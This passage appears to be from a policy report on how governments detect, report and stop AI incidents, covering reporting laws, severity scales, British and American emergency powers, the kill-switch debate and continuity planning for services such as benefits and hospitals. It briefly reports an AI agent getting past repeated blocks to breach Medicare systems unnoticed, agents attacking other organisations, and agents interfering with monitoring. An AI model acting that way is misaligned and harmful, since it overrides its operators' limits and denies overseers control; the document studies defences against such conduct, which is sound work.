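Even a 24-hour reporting deadline is too long for a fast emergency. In the payments and hospital example, officials have six hours between the first credible alert and the loss of services, so a company that took the full 24 hours would report the disaster after everybody had noticed it. Reporting laws are useful for slow incidents and for finding patterns across many small ones. In a fast incident, the company needs a telephone number for reaching officials and an employee with permission to call it.

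Australia is moving towards requiring AI companies to report incidents. In October a parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents, much as Wasil and colleagues had suggested, and an OpenAI executive told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This is weaker than the requirement to report immediately that Computertrends described. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) confirms that the published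 review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government plans AI legislation for 2027.

### The American practices of 16 October

The ten key practices that three US agencies published on 16 October 2026 also cover the earlier steps. National Law Review groups the practices into five stages. Under the first two practices, companies should prepare for a test by putting technical controls in place, training staff, running drills and assessing the risks. Under the next two, they should watch for unexpected activity and make sure that agents can't interfere with the monitoring. During an incident, they should preserve the evidence and shut down the activity. Before restarting, they should check that the strengthened controls would have caught what went wrong.

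The last three practices cover communication with affected organisations, the government and the public. Companies should tell every organisation whose systems an agent compromised, even if it wasn't the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with its responders. After companies have made the reports that the law requires, the agencies invite them to send details of control incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the National Security Agency.

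The agencies address the practices mainly to organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but companies that only use agents can apply them too. A law firm writing in National Law Review expects the voluntary practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which could give them some force in contracts and lawsuits. The monitoring practices might have shortened the 55 days before discovery if OpenAI had followed them in June, which no reporting law could have done, but they would not have helped Services Australia to read its email.

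### How severity scales work

Once a report arrives, somebody has to decide how serious the incident is. They assign it a level on a severity scale agreed beforehand, and that level determines who hears about the incident and how soon. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, sorts cyberattacks into six categories. The lowest covers an attack on an individual, which local police handle, and the highest is a national emergency in which ministers take charge.

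A scale based only on harm would give the Medicare breach a low score. The international 0-to-7 scale for nuclear events handles such incidents better because it also counts how many layers of protection failed. A reactor that loses most of its safety systems without releasing any radiation can still reach level 3. Scored similarly, the Medicare breach would rate low for harm but higher for failed protection, because the agent got past repeated blocks and neither organisation noticed for weeks. Such a scale would also explain why Marles could call the impact minor on the same day that Albanese called the incident unacceptable.

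Responders need to be able to assign a level within minutes, using facts they already have. They can tell on the first night whether the agent has reached systems outside the company, but may need weeks to find out whether it was acting without instructions. They should also be able to raise the level without anyone having to admit that the first one was wrong.

### How Britain convenes COBR

*The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's guide to managing crises, describes three levels of response. Local services handle most emergencies. If an emergency severely affects one sector, or several sectors to a lesser degree, the lead department takes over. The most serious emergencies go to the crisis committee COBR (Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms). These have national consequences that spread between sectors, or exceed what the lead department can coordinate.

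The route to a COBR meeting begins with the COBR Unit, a Cabinet Office team that keeps watch around the clock. After a notification, officials assess the incident's scale and severity and alert ministers where appropriate. Either the lead department or the Cabinet Office can decide that the response should move up to COBR. The Cabinet Office then advises the Prime Minister's Office on whether to convene a meeting. If it is unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office coordinates the response until that is settled. This rule would help during an AI incident, but it doesn't give any department a reason to prepare for one.

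The thresholds are only indicative, and most describe consequences that are already visible, such as significant disruption to everyday life. An AI warning may require officials to act before then. In the hospital example, they have one hour to decide whether to halt the model, and every hospital is still working normally during that hour, so waiting for disruption would mean acting too late.

Two parts of *The Amber Book* would let that official act sooner. The legal definition of an emergency covers events that may cause serious damage but haven't yet. COBR's thresholds include a rare event that "differs substantially from existing planning assumptions", which would describe almost any serious AI incident while the government has so few planning assumptions about AI. But an official would have to make that argument to the Prime Minister's Office at night, with little time. It would be easier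 if ministers had agreed a specific trigger in advance, such as a credible report that an agent has reached the systems of two essential services and that its operator can't stop it. Ministers couldn't simply copy a trigger from AI companies, because Somani and colleagues found that the companies' safety frameworks differ on when to escalate a risk.

### False alarms

People who receive many false alarms stop responding to them, and AI monitoring could produce many. Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks a day and ten of those involve a real escape. A monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other tasks. The company gets about 1,009 alerts a day, of which nine are real, so an official who received all of them would be right to assume that any given alert was false.

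The company can reduce the number by checking alerts before passing them on. If its analysts dismissed 99% of the false ones and kept all the real ones, about 19 would remain, roughly half of them genuine. A severity scale would then identify the few serious enough to wake someone for. Checking takes time, though, and OpenAI let 29 days pass while doing it. A sensible limit would be a few hours, after which the company would report what it has and mark it as unconfirmed.

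Governments can also respond to a doubtful warning in stages. In the hospital example, moving to paper is much less disruptive than switching off a model that half the economy may be using. Officials can start the changeover on weak evidence and wait for stronger evidence before ordering the model switched off. Hoaxes, which Gallagher mentioned, can be addressed more simply with an authenticated channel that only registered AI companies can use.

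### Too many reports

A broad duty could also overwhelm an agency with genuine but trivial reports. Ortega's definition is vulnerable to this, because researchers regularly find new ways around a model's safeguards and each discovery might weaken some claim. Companies that fear penalties would report everything, and a small agency with 11 people on its watch desk would spend its time filing the reports.

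The agency can limit the burden by setting different deadlines for different information. A short first notice could give the time, the systems affected and whether the activity has stopped, with the full account to follow. Near misses could be reported in a monthly batch unless they reach a certain severity. Staff would still have to read the reports, so the agency's budget has to grow with the reporting duty.

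Heavy penalties, however, could discourage companies from looking for incidents they would be punished for. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach because it chose to search old records. The Australian government intends to fine companies that break its rules, but HeadTopics reports that those making timely reports can expect some protection from penalties. This protection would work best if it also covered old incidents that a company finds by searching, with the reporting deadline running from the discovery. The government would then need to separately require companies to monitor for incidents, or they could still benefit from not looking.

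### Commercial secrecy

AI companies argue that early disclosure can reveal trade secrets or alert attackers to unrepaired flaws. The second concern is a good reason to delay publication. OpenAI puts incidents that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track", which appears to allow such delays for security reasons, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving models on 16 September but did not include the Medicare breach.

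The organisation with the flaw needs to hear about it first, because it is the one that can repair it. A private notice to Services Australia on 13 August would have revealed nothing to attackers. California's law similarly exempts incident reports from public records requests, so a company can tell the state without telling its competitors.

Trade secrets are a bigger problem when investigators want details of how a model works, and a government whose staff may come from or leave for rival companies will find it hard to promise complete confidentiality. But an official deciding whether to wake a minister needs to know which systems an agent has reached, whether it is still running and who can stop it, not how the model works.

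## Emergency powers and the means of stopping an AI system

Once a warning reaches a minister, the government's options depend on what the law lets it order and who can carry out the order. In July OpenAI halted its own agents without waiting for a government to ask. A legal order would help if another company refused to stop, or if it was willing to stop but feared that its customers would sue.

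In the payments and hospital example, officials might want five things in the first hours:

- information from the developer, such as which customers use the model and what its agents have done
- suspension of the model, either everywhere or for particular customers
- isolation of a data centre, which means cutting its network connections but leaving the machines on so that investigators can examine them
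- restrictions on network traffic between the agents and the hospitals
- help from private engineers who know the systems

### What British law allows

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is Britain's general emergency law. Part 2 lets the government make temporary regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. The monarch normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if arranging for the monarch to do so would cause serious delay.

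The Act allows emergency regulations only if an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen. The regulations must be urgent and necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it, and ministers must think existing laws might be too slow or too weak. The damage need only be threatened, and the Act's examples include disruption to health services and the supply of money. The payments and hospital example would therefore probably qualify during the six hours of warning.

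The regulations could make a developer hand over records, ban the use of a named model or let officials requisition equipment. They could also create offences punishable by up to three months in prison. They must be proportionate and can't amend the Human Rights Act. They expire after 30 days, or sooner if either House of Parliament doesn't approve them within seven days of receiving them.

On paper this covers all five orders, at least for companies and machines in Britain. But the government relied on other laws during Covid-19, and no court has had to decide whether Part 2 extends to an AI model. Officials also couldn't write regulations from scratch in the hour they have in the example. They could draft them now and leave blanks for the name of the model and the places affected, much as they prepared draft legislation for an influenza pandemic. The Cabinet Office has called for views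 on a coming review of the Act, and the review would be a good opportunity to settle how the Act applies to AI.

The Communications Act 2003 gives ministers a narrower power over network traffic. They can direct Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a telecoms provider's service to protect public safety or national security. They could probably use this power to cut a data centre's connections, but it gives them no control over the model itself.

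### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposals

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", as quoted in Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. That claim is too strong if the 2004 Act applies as broadly as its wording suggests. But ministers with an hour to decide would take a large risk by relying on a power that nobody has tested.

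The Centre wants an AI bill to give the government emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. It calls the current reliance on companies' voluntary commitments "imperfect and fragile".

These powers belong to a wider framework that the Centre modelled on Britain's approach to biological security. According to Whittaker, its four objectives are anticipation, prevention, preparation and response. Anticipation means getting information about threats from advanced AI and using it to plan scenarios. Prevention means government and companies managing known risks. Preparation means regularly testing the response, with leading AI companies taking part. Response includes the emergency powers and a duty to report serious incidents. The Centre also wants a published national AI security strategy, so that somebody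 is accountable for all four objectives.

The emergency powers would work much better with the rest of the framework in place. An official can't direct a company quickly without knowing whom to call, and an exercise is an easy way to find out. The powers would still need a threshold for using them, a time limit and some way of applying them to foreign companies.

### What American law allows

No US emergency statute plainly lets the president halt an AI model, so officials would have to adapt laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

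The Stafford Act, the main disaster law, lets the president declare an emergency when states need federal help to save lives or protect property, usually after a governor asks. A declaration would bring money and staff to hospitals that had lost their systems, but it wouldn't let the president give orders to an AI company. The act reserves its larger aid programmes for "major disasters", meaning natural catastrophes and any fire, flood or explosion, so an AI outage probably wouldn't qualify.

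The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over facilities for wire communication, but only after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. Congress had telegraph and telephone companies in mind. The wording might cover internet cables and perhaps data centres, but no president has used the power to shut down part of the internet.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies to unusual and extraordinary threats that come at least partly from abroad. After declaring an emergency, the president can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. This power might work against a foreign company's model, but not against an American model whose failure has no foreign connection. The act also exempts most exchanges of information. Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on the Chinese-owned app TikTok. People who share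 an open-weight model could make the same argument.

The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and allocate materials, services and facilities. Its definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. The act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in a 2023 order to require reports from developers of the most powerful models, but President Trump revoked that order in 2025. Officials might use the act to obtain computing capacity or an engineering company's services during an incident. Using it to stop a product would be a novel reading of a law about production. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

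Presidents can't easily fill these gaps on their own authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because no statute allowed it.

Some state governors may have clearer legal authority to stop an AI system. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted in October 2026 that many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include any man-made event that threatens life or property. After declaring a disaster, a governor can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property, which might include a data centre. But a governor's orders apply only within the state, and a model can run in several states at once.

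| Order | Best legal basis in Britain | Best legal basis in the United States | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information from a developer | Emergency regulations under the 2004 Act | Defense Production Act | Whether a company would have to answer within hours |
| Suspension of a model | Emergency regulations | Economic-emergency law, if the threat is foreign | Whether the exemption for information protects a model |
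| Isolation of a data centre | Emergency regulations | A governor's power over property; the 1934 act in war or under threat of war | Whether a data centre is a communications facility |
| Restriction of traffic | Communications Act 2003 | The 1934 act, on the same condition | Whether the 1934 act covers the internet |
| Help from private experts | Contracts; possibly emergency regulations | Stafford Act funding; Defense Production Act | Whether the government could compel unwilling engineers to work |

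The AI Kill Switch Act would fill part of the American gap by creating a power specifically for AI, but it was still at a very early stage in September, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

### The British dispute over a shutdown power

British politicians had been arguing over a similar power since May 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, wanted to add "last-resort powers" to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that ministers could shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, signed his proposal. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the proposal as a response to the risk of a large-scale emergency.

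*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would let ministers act only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services. A reasonable likelihood of disruption would be enough, so ministers could act before services such as hospitals failed.

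The power covered only AI that a data centre made available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in the UK. It probably would not have covered an internal prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face, even if the prototype had run on machines in Britain.

The text's most practical provisions would have required data centres to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, set up a secure channel for receiving the order and hold regular exercises. Without such a channel, a night manager would have good reason to ignore a call from someone claiming to be a minister. Before restarting, operators would have had to report what happened and take steps to prevent a repeat.

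Ministers would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order. The High Court could have cancelled measures that ministers took to enforce the rules, or awarded compensation. But Sobel set no maximum length for a shutdown.

The Commons debated new clauses for the bill on 16 June, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). In early September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, took up the idea in the House of Lords. His amendment would have let the state intervene if a model malfunctioned, and ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that he also wanted a power to shut data centres. He called this a "vital safety net" and, TechRadar reports, stressed that it was a last resort. His main legal argument was that the government lacked a "clear statutory power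 to direct an emergency shutdown". The 2004 Act might already provide such a power, but not clearly.

The government rejected the call for a kill switch on 11 September. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), a spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking access in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing models elsewhere. The government said that companies were responsible for making their products safe, that the AI Security Institute would continue to study emerging risks, and that the bill would already improve the security of essential services and data centres. Officials added that they were exploring whether the most significant risks needed further targeted measures, which would have to be proportionate.

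Only the first two of these reasons address whether a shutdown would work. Neither research nor a company's duty to make its product safe helps a minister once the product has failed. The refusal also treated the amendment as a proposal about AI in general, but Clement-Jones had proposed a way to stop a particular system in an emergency.

UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a list of amendments for the Lords committee, includes government proposals for a different kind of emergency power, "vendor-related directions". Ministers could tell an essential service to stop using, disable or modify a supplier's product if they thought its use could threaten national security. The supplier could be anywhere in the world. Ministers could therefore order a hospital group to disconnect its AI agents without giving any order to the company that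 made them.

The procedure seems better suited to dealing with a risky equipment supplier than to an emergency at night. Ministers would normally have to consult the hospital and the supplier, unless this was impracticable or would harm national security, and give the hospital a reasonable period to comply. They could direct only organisations already identified in regulations. Both Houses would usually approve those regulations first, but in an urgent case a minister could make them at once, and they would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. If an accident closed hospitals but involved no hostile state, people might also dispute whether it threatened national security.

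The government proposed 64 amendments in all, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Lord Holmes, a peer who follows AI policy, warned that some of them could force companies to get security clearance for technology contracts. It was still uncertain how far the bill covered AI services. Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment to find out whether one of the bill's definitions included large language models and chatbots, according to an August list published by UK Parliament.

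The government's position began to change on 12 October, when it announced its work on responding to incidents involving AI agents. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the state "cannot rely solely" on AI companies to assess and manage the risks. He said the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against loss of control, but he did not promise a shutdown power. Woollacott reported that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said the package contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

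A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says its purpose was to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that consultation and detailed regulations would follow. Smith (2026) is more critical in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, saying the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and sanction any that refused. She also complained that Parliament was likely to have only one real chance to scrutinise it, on 26 October.

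Inspection and testing could make an emergency less likely, but neither account describes a power to order a shutdown. So within about six weeks the government had gone from stressing companies' own responsibility to seeking legal control over them, but it had not accepted the power Clement-Jones wanted.

### A model hosted in Britain

Britain is best able to turn off an AI model when it runs in a British data centre, because the machines and their operators are under British law and an engineer can disconnect the machines. A shutdown would stop the copies in that building, although it wouldn't repair any records they had already changed. If the same model runs in several buildings, officials also need the developer or its customers to tell them which ones.

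An order to stop an AI system causes less disruption if it is narrowly targeted. Suppose a data centre serves 300 organisations and 12 of them use the faulty model. Suspending the model affects those 12, but closing the data centre also cuts off the other 288, one of which might be an ambulance service. Ministers should therefore order a full closure only if nobody can isolate the model in time.

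### A model hosted abroad

Most of the advanced models that Britain uses come from American or Chinese companies. If a model runs on machines abroad, the British government can stop hospitals from using it or have telecoms companies block the service, but it can't send anyone to switch the model off.

Blocking an AI service works when the danger comes from British organisations using it. If agents in a hospital's software are changing access rights on instructions from a model overseas, cutting the connection stops those instructions. Blocking does much less against agents that attack Britain from outside. A model running in another country could still break into a hospital in Manchester even if people there could no longer use it as a chatbot. In that case the government's argument is largely right, and Britain's best option is to ask the developer or the host government to halt the model.

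Britain has limited leverage when it makes requests of AI companies. According to LBC, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had given one of its latest models only to vetted American organisations and withheld it from Britain's AI Security Institute. By October the institute was testing the newest models again, after what Narayan described as weeks of work with the companies and the US government. That would be too slow for an official who needs a system halted within two hours.

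Blocking foreign models can also weaken Britain's defences, because security teams use them to find software flaws. Smith gives the example of researchers who used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. She also cites research that, compared with the US, 7% of model releases arrived late or not at all in the UK, and 11% in the EU. She attributes the delays to regulatory friction and fears that new powers over foreign developers would make them worse. This objection is stronger against broad inspection powers than against a shutdown order that ministers might use once in ten years.

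ITPro reports the argument that a kill switch solves only half the problem while British companies depend heavily on foreign technology. In an emergency, the location of the machines matters more than the developer's nationality. Ministers could have an American model disconnected if it were running in a British data centre.

### An open-weight model

The government's claim is closest to the truth for open-weight models. Ministers could order particular hospitals to disconnect their copies, tell data centres to stop running the model and ask websites to remove the download. These steps would protect the hospitals and slow the model's spread, but anyone who already had a copy could keep using it, in Britain or elsewhere.

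A total ban would also block legitimate uses of a model. If a government had banned the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack, the investigators would have lost a tool they were relying on. An order that names the affected installations is easier to enforce than a ban on the model, and it doesn't affect anyone else's copies.

### A system on which hospitals depend

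Switching off an AI service that hospitals depend on harms patients, and the harm could be large. An attack on a supplier to London hospitals in 2024 led to the postponement of more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, according to the UK Government's policy statement on the cyber bill.

The payments and hospital example can show how sure officials need to be before ordering a halt. With the AI service off, the 40 hospitals turn away 2,000 emergency patients a day. Suppose the alert is true, and the outage lasts three days if officials halt the agents but ten if they leave them running to damage more records. The halt then prevents 14,000 patients from being turned away. If the alert is false, the halt causes an unnecessary one-day outage, and 2,000 patients are turned away. On these invented figures, officials should order the halt if they think the alert has more than a one-in-eight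 chance of being true.

Now suppose the order also imposes a one-day cutoff on 80 similar hospitals that have no problem. A halt based on a false alarm would affect 6,000 patients, and a correct halt would spare 10,000 rather than 14,000. To justify the order, the alert would need a three-in-eight chance of being true. A wide order therefore needs much stronger evidence than a narrow one, even when the threat is the same.

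Hospitals can make a narrow order easier by keeping their own way to disconnect AI agents. In August the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to limit what AI agents can access, monitor them and remain able to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). A hospital might first remove the agents' permission to change records while still letting staff read those records. This would preserve part of the service and might give officials time to check the alert before ordering more drastic action.

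### The case for limits set beforehand

Ministers could use a power to switch off data centres to shut down a newspaper or an opposition party's email. The Cato Institute therefore argues that legislators should set limits on this power in law before anyone is tempted to abuse it. It worries that fear of AI will make emergency powers seem normal before there is an emergency. It cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, and another 46% thought this significantly or moderately likely.

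During the Covid-19 pandemic, Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. Governors had already used their emergency powers by then, which the Cato Institute says made the reforms reactive and needlessly partisan.

For AI, it proposes an objective trigger for declaring an emergency, such as a finding by technical experts independent of the company involved. Public anxiety would not be enough, nor would an internal company warning that no outsider had examined. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and fresh evidence. The law would also list the powers available for an AI incident and exclude the most sweeping ones, such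 as commandeering property.

A government may have to act before anyone can meet such a test. The Cato Institute replies that none of its reforms would stop a governor from responding in the first hours. That is true of the vote and the expiry date, but the trigger could delay a response. METR published its independent review of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended. A quick finding would take less time than a full report, but officials in the hospital example have one hour, and their only evidence may be the company's own alert.

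A better arrangement would let ministers act on weaker evidence when an order is limited in scope. For instance, a minister who reasonably believed that an AI system was about to cause serious harm could suspend named users' access to it for 48 hours. The order would end unless independent experts supported it within that time. Ministers would need the experts' support before ordering a nationwide suspension or closing a data centre, unless the operator had no narrower way to stop the system. Hospitals that didn't yet trust the AI agents could stay disconnected after an order expired.

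A trigger for emergency powers, like an emergency plan, could fail to cover the incident that actually happens if it is tied too closely to one scenario. Legislators can accept a somewhat broader trigger if the first order issued under it is narrow and brief.

Legislative review would do less to correct a mistake in a short emergency. The 2004 Act gives Parliament seven days to approve emergency regulations, the Cato proposal allows about 14, and the urgent procedure in the government's amendments allows 28. A three-day outage would be over before any of those deadlines. A quick court hearing and a right to compensation would do more for people harmed by a mistaken order. Compensation would also make it easier for a company to obey immediately and argue about the cost afterwards.

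## Keeping government and essential services running

Shutting down a faulty AI model may stop the damage, but while it is off, hospitals still have to treat patients and governments have to pay pensions. Continuity planning covers that period. It deals with the loss of services from any cause, so it fits within all-hazards planning.

### The steps of a continuity plan

At an agency that pays benefits, for example, planners first identify the essential functions, meaning the work that people can't go without for long. These include paying people who have no other income, but not publishing statistics. The list has to be short because staff working on paper can't do everything.

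Planners then set the longest tolerable outage for each function. A statistical report can be a month late without hurting anyone, while a missed payment may leave a family without food the next day. Ministers should approve these limits along with the other planning assumptions, because setting them means deciding how many people may go unpaid and for how long.

The next step is to trace what each service depends on. Paying a pension requires a record of what each person is owed, software to calculate it, a connection to the bank and staff who can log in. Each of these has suppliers, which have suppliers of their own. Planners may find that a website and its backup helpline use the same network, so a single failure could stop both.

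Planners can then provide an alternative, such as a second system, a slower manual method or a buffer. For example, an agency can create a buffer by sending payment instructions to the bank several days early. This costs little, but the buffer runs out after those few days.

The plan must also delegate authority in writing to someone who can act when the usual decision-maker cannot be reached. Finally, staff rehearse switching to the alternative and back. Switching back is easy to neglect, although it may take much longer than the outage.

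### Agencies and constitutional government

American guidance separates continuity of operations, which is each agency's job, from enduring constitutional government, in which the president, Congress and the courts work together to preserve the constitutional system. Either can fail while the other continues. An agency could, for example, keep paying pensions while nobody knows who is running the country. In Federal Continuity Directive 1, issued in 2017, FEMA told agencies to have their essential functions running within 12 hours of activating a plan and to sustain them for up to 30 days. President Trump ordered a review of national continuity policy in 2025, which could change those figures.

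In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act requires councils, emergency services and many health bodies to plan to keep working in an emergency, as far as is reasonably practicable. The duty doesn't cover the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and the state pension. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may leave a similar gap, since ministers have proposed only to review whether its rules should cover government services, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

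The US has a statutory line of succession to the presidency, but Britain has no equivalent for its prime minister. When Boris Johnson went into intensive care in April 2020, Dominic Raab stood in because Johnson had asked him to. The Cold War-era War Book had to account for the death of most of the Cabinet. An AI incident seems more likely to leave ministers alive but unable to reach their departments, or to make departments doubt that an order came from them.

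### What AI changes

AI makes dependencies harder to trace. A hospital and a bank may buy products from different companies without knowing that both products rely on the same model, or on models hosted by the same cloud provider. POST, which briefs the UK Parliament on science, reports that large American technology companies account for about two thirds of the European cloud market.

Suppose a service and its backup are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If both depend on one provider and fail only when it does, they are down together 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, so the backup does not reduce downtime.

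In October 2026, an outage in Google's cloud services stopped some British customers of Lloyds, HSBC and Revolut from reaching or moving their money, according to Eastern Eye's *Britons warned not to rely on one bank*. A failed AI model could affect competing firms in the same way, though the outage didn't necessarily involve AI. A deliberate shutdown could too, so officials need a list of who depends on a model before they order anyone to switch it off.

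Responders may also depend on the tools that have failed. A security team that uses an AI model to read its logs can't trust the results if that model is under suspicion. The team could instead use a model on the organisation's own machines, as Hugging Face did in July. POST notes that local models can keep a facility working when its network is compromised, although they cope less well with large and complex tasks. The local model should also be different from the suspect one, or it may have the same fault.

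False messages are a further problem. In 2025 somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable. During an outage, people expect unusual instructions from unfamiliar numbers, and their normal ways of checking may be down. An agency can prepare by printing a list of telephone numbers, requiring staff to call back before they act, and having two people approve any large payment. These checks take minutes, so the plan has to leave time for them before a decision.

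### A benefits service without its network for five days

In this invented example, a benefits service loses its AI tools and its network for five working days. A "case" is a new claim or a change in someone's circumstances.

| Feature | Assumption |
|---|---|
| New cases | 18,000 a day, of which 3,600 are urgent |
| Caseworkers | 1,000 |
| Pace with the network and AI tools | 20 cases each a day |
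| Pace with the network only | 12 cases each a day |
| Pace on paper | 5 cases each a day |
| Regular payments | 100,000 a day, with the next three days' instructions already at the bank |

The AI tools normally pick out the urgent cases. Sorting by hand takes two minutes a case, or 600 hours a day, which is full-time work for 80 people. The other 920 staff can process 4,600 cases a day on paper, enough for all 3,600 urgent cases and 1,000 others. If staff skipped the sorting and took cases in order of arrival, they would finish 5,000 a day but reach only about 1,000 of the urgent ones.

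Over five days 90,000 cases arrive and staff complete 23,000, which leaves a backlog of 67,000.

Regular payments continue for three days because the bank already has the instructions. On the fourth and fifth days, 200,000 payments would fail, worth £104 million if the average were £520, as it is at the DWP. To prevent this, the service could arrange in advance for the bank to repeat each person's last payment from a copy of the file stored offline. If 4% of people's circumstances had changed, 8,000 payments would be wrong, but the other 192,000 people would get the right money on time. Somebody would need authority to spend £104 million based on old records, and the bank would have to know that the instruction was genuine. The bank could also agree in advance to pay only the accounts in the stored file, so that an impostor couldn't add new ones.

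When the network and the AI tools return, staff must also enter the paper decisions and correct the wrong payments. If entering a decision takes a fifth as long as a normal case, the 23,000 decisions add the equivalent of 4,600 cases. The corrections add another 8,000, bringing the backlog to 79,600. The service can process 20,000 cases a day but receives 18,000 new ones, so it can clear only 2,000 a day from the backlog. It therefore needs 40 working days, or eight weeks, to recover from a five-day outage. Overtime that raised output by a fifth would shorten this to 14 working days.

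If the network returns but engineers need ten more working days to check the AI tools, staff can process 12,000 cases a day during that time. The backlog grows by 6,000 a day and reaches 139,600, which would take another 70 working days to clear at the normal pace.

Without AI, the service would need 1,500 caseworkers just to keep up. If it cut its staff to 1,000 when it adopted the tools, it saved 500 salaries but lost the people who could have done the work if the tools failed. Keeping all 500 would cancel much of the saving. Training staff in other departments and borrowing them when needed would be cheaper, provided those departments don't depend on the same tools.

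### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

At about 9pm on Thursday 26 November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) took down its online services after detecting suspicious activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Welfare and Pension Services Taken Offline Following Cyber Incident*. The department serves around 20 million people. They could no longer make new claims online or sign in to their accounts for the state pension or Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age.

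The shutdown spread beyond the department. Freedom Bunker's *Britain’s Benefits System Goes Dark After Hackers Hit The Welfare Department* (2026) reported that Northern Ireland lost its online benefit services because they run on the same systems, and that Highland Council in Scotland cut off access to several of those systems as a precaution. Cybernews' *UK government’s benefits system taken offline after cyber incident* reported that the shutdown also affected Tell Us Once, which lets a bereaved family report a death to several departments together.

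Regular payments continued. The Department for Work and Pensions makes about 2.5 million a day, worth some £1.3 billion, according to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, said the department clears payments several days in advance. Some people reported missing money, but the department said it had seen no sign of a link to the attack.

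Helplines and job centres kept their usual hours, so the helplines were closed over the weekend. On the Monday, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) put an extra 600 staff on them. It asked people to call only if the matter was urgent and promised not to penalise anyone who missed an appointment because of the attack, according to its *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*. People who couldn't claim online could have their claims backdated where appropriate. Backdating protects the amount people are owed but doesn't help them buy food that week, so urgent cases also needed a telephone route.

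Universal Credit accounts came back online on Wednesday 2 December, though new claimants still had to prove their identity by phone or in person. The state pension and child maintenance services returned about a week after the attack, according to LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*.

The department said it had "well-rehearsed plans", according to LondonLovesBusiness' *State pension and Universal Credit portals remain offline*, and the continued payments support that claim. But the payment system itself apparently kept running, so the attack didn't show what would happen if that system stopped for longer than the buffer lasts. An attack on the Legal Aid Agency in April 2025 was harder to work around in this respect, because it hit the online services that lawyers use to log their work and get paid, according to Parallel Parliament's *Legal Aid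 Agency* (2025).

Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio praised the quick shutdown but said such precautions are often a "symptom of limited containment" (ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*). An organisation that can't tell how far an intruder has got has to switch off everything. Old systems make this more likely, and POST reports that 28% of public sector computer systems were "risky legacy" in 2024. Illumio sells containment products, but Dearing's description fits what the department did.

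The government's claim that AI was used in the cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is stronger than the evidence it has made public. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* quotes Burnham telling members of parliament on 30 November that "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". It also quotes him saying in the same session that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" the use of AI tools, which describes an inference. Speed alone is weak evidence, since attackers have long used ordinary automated programs.

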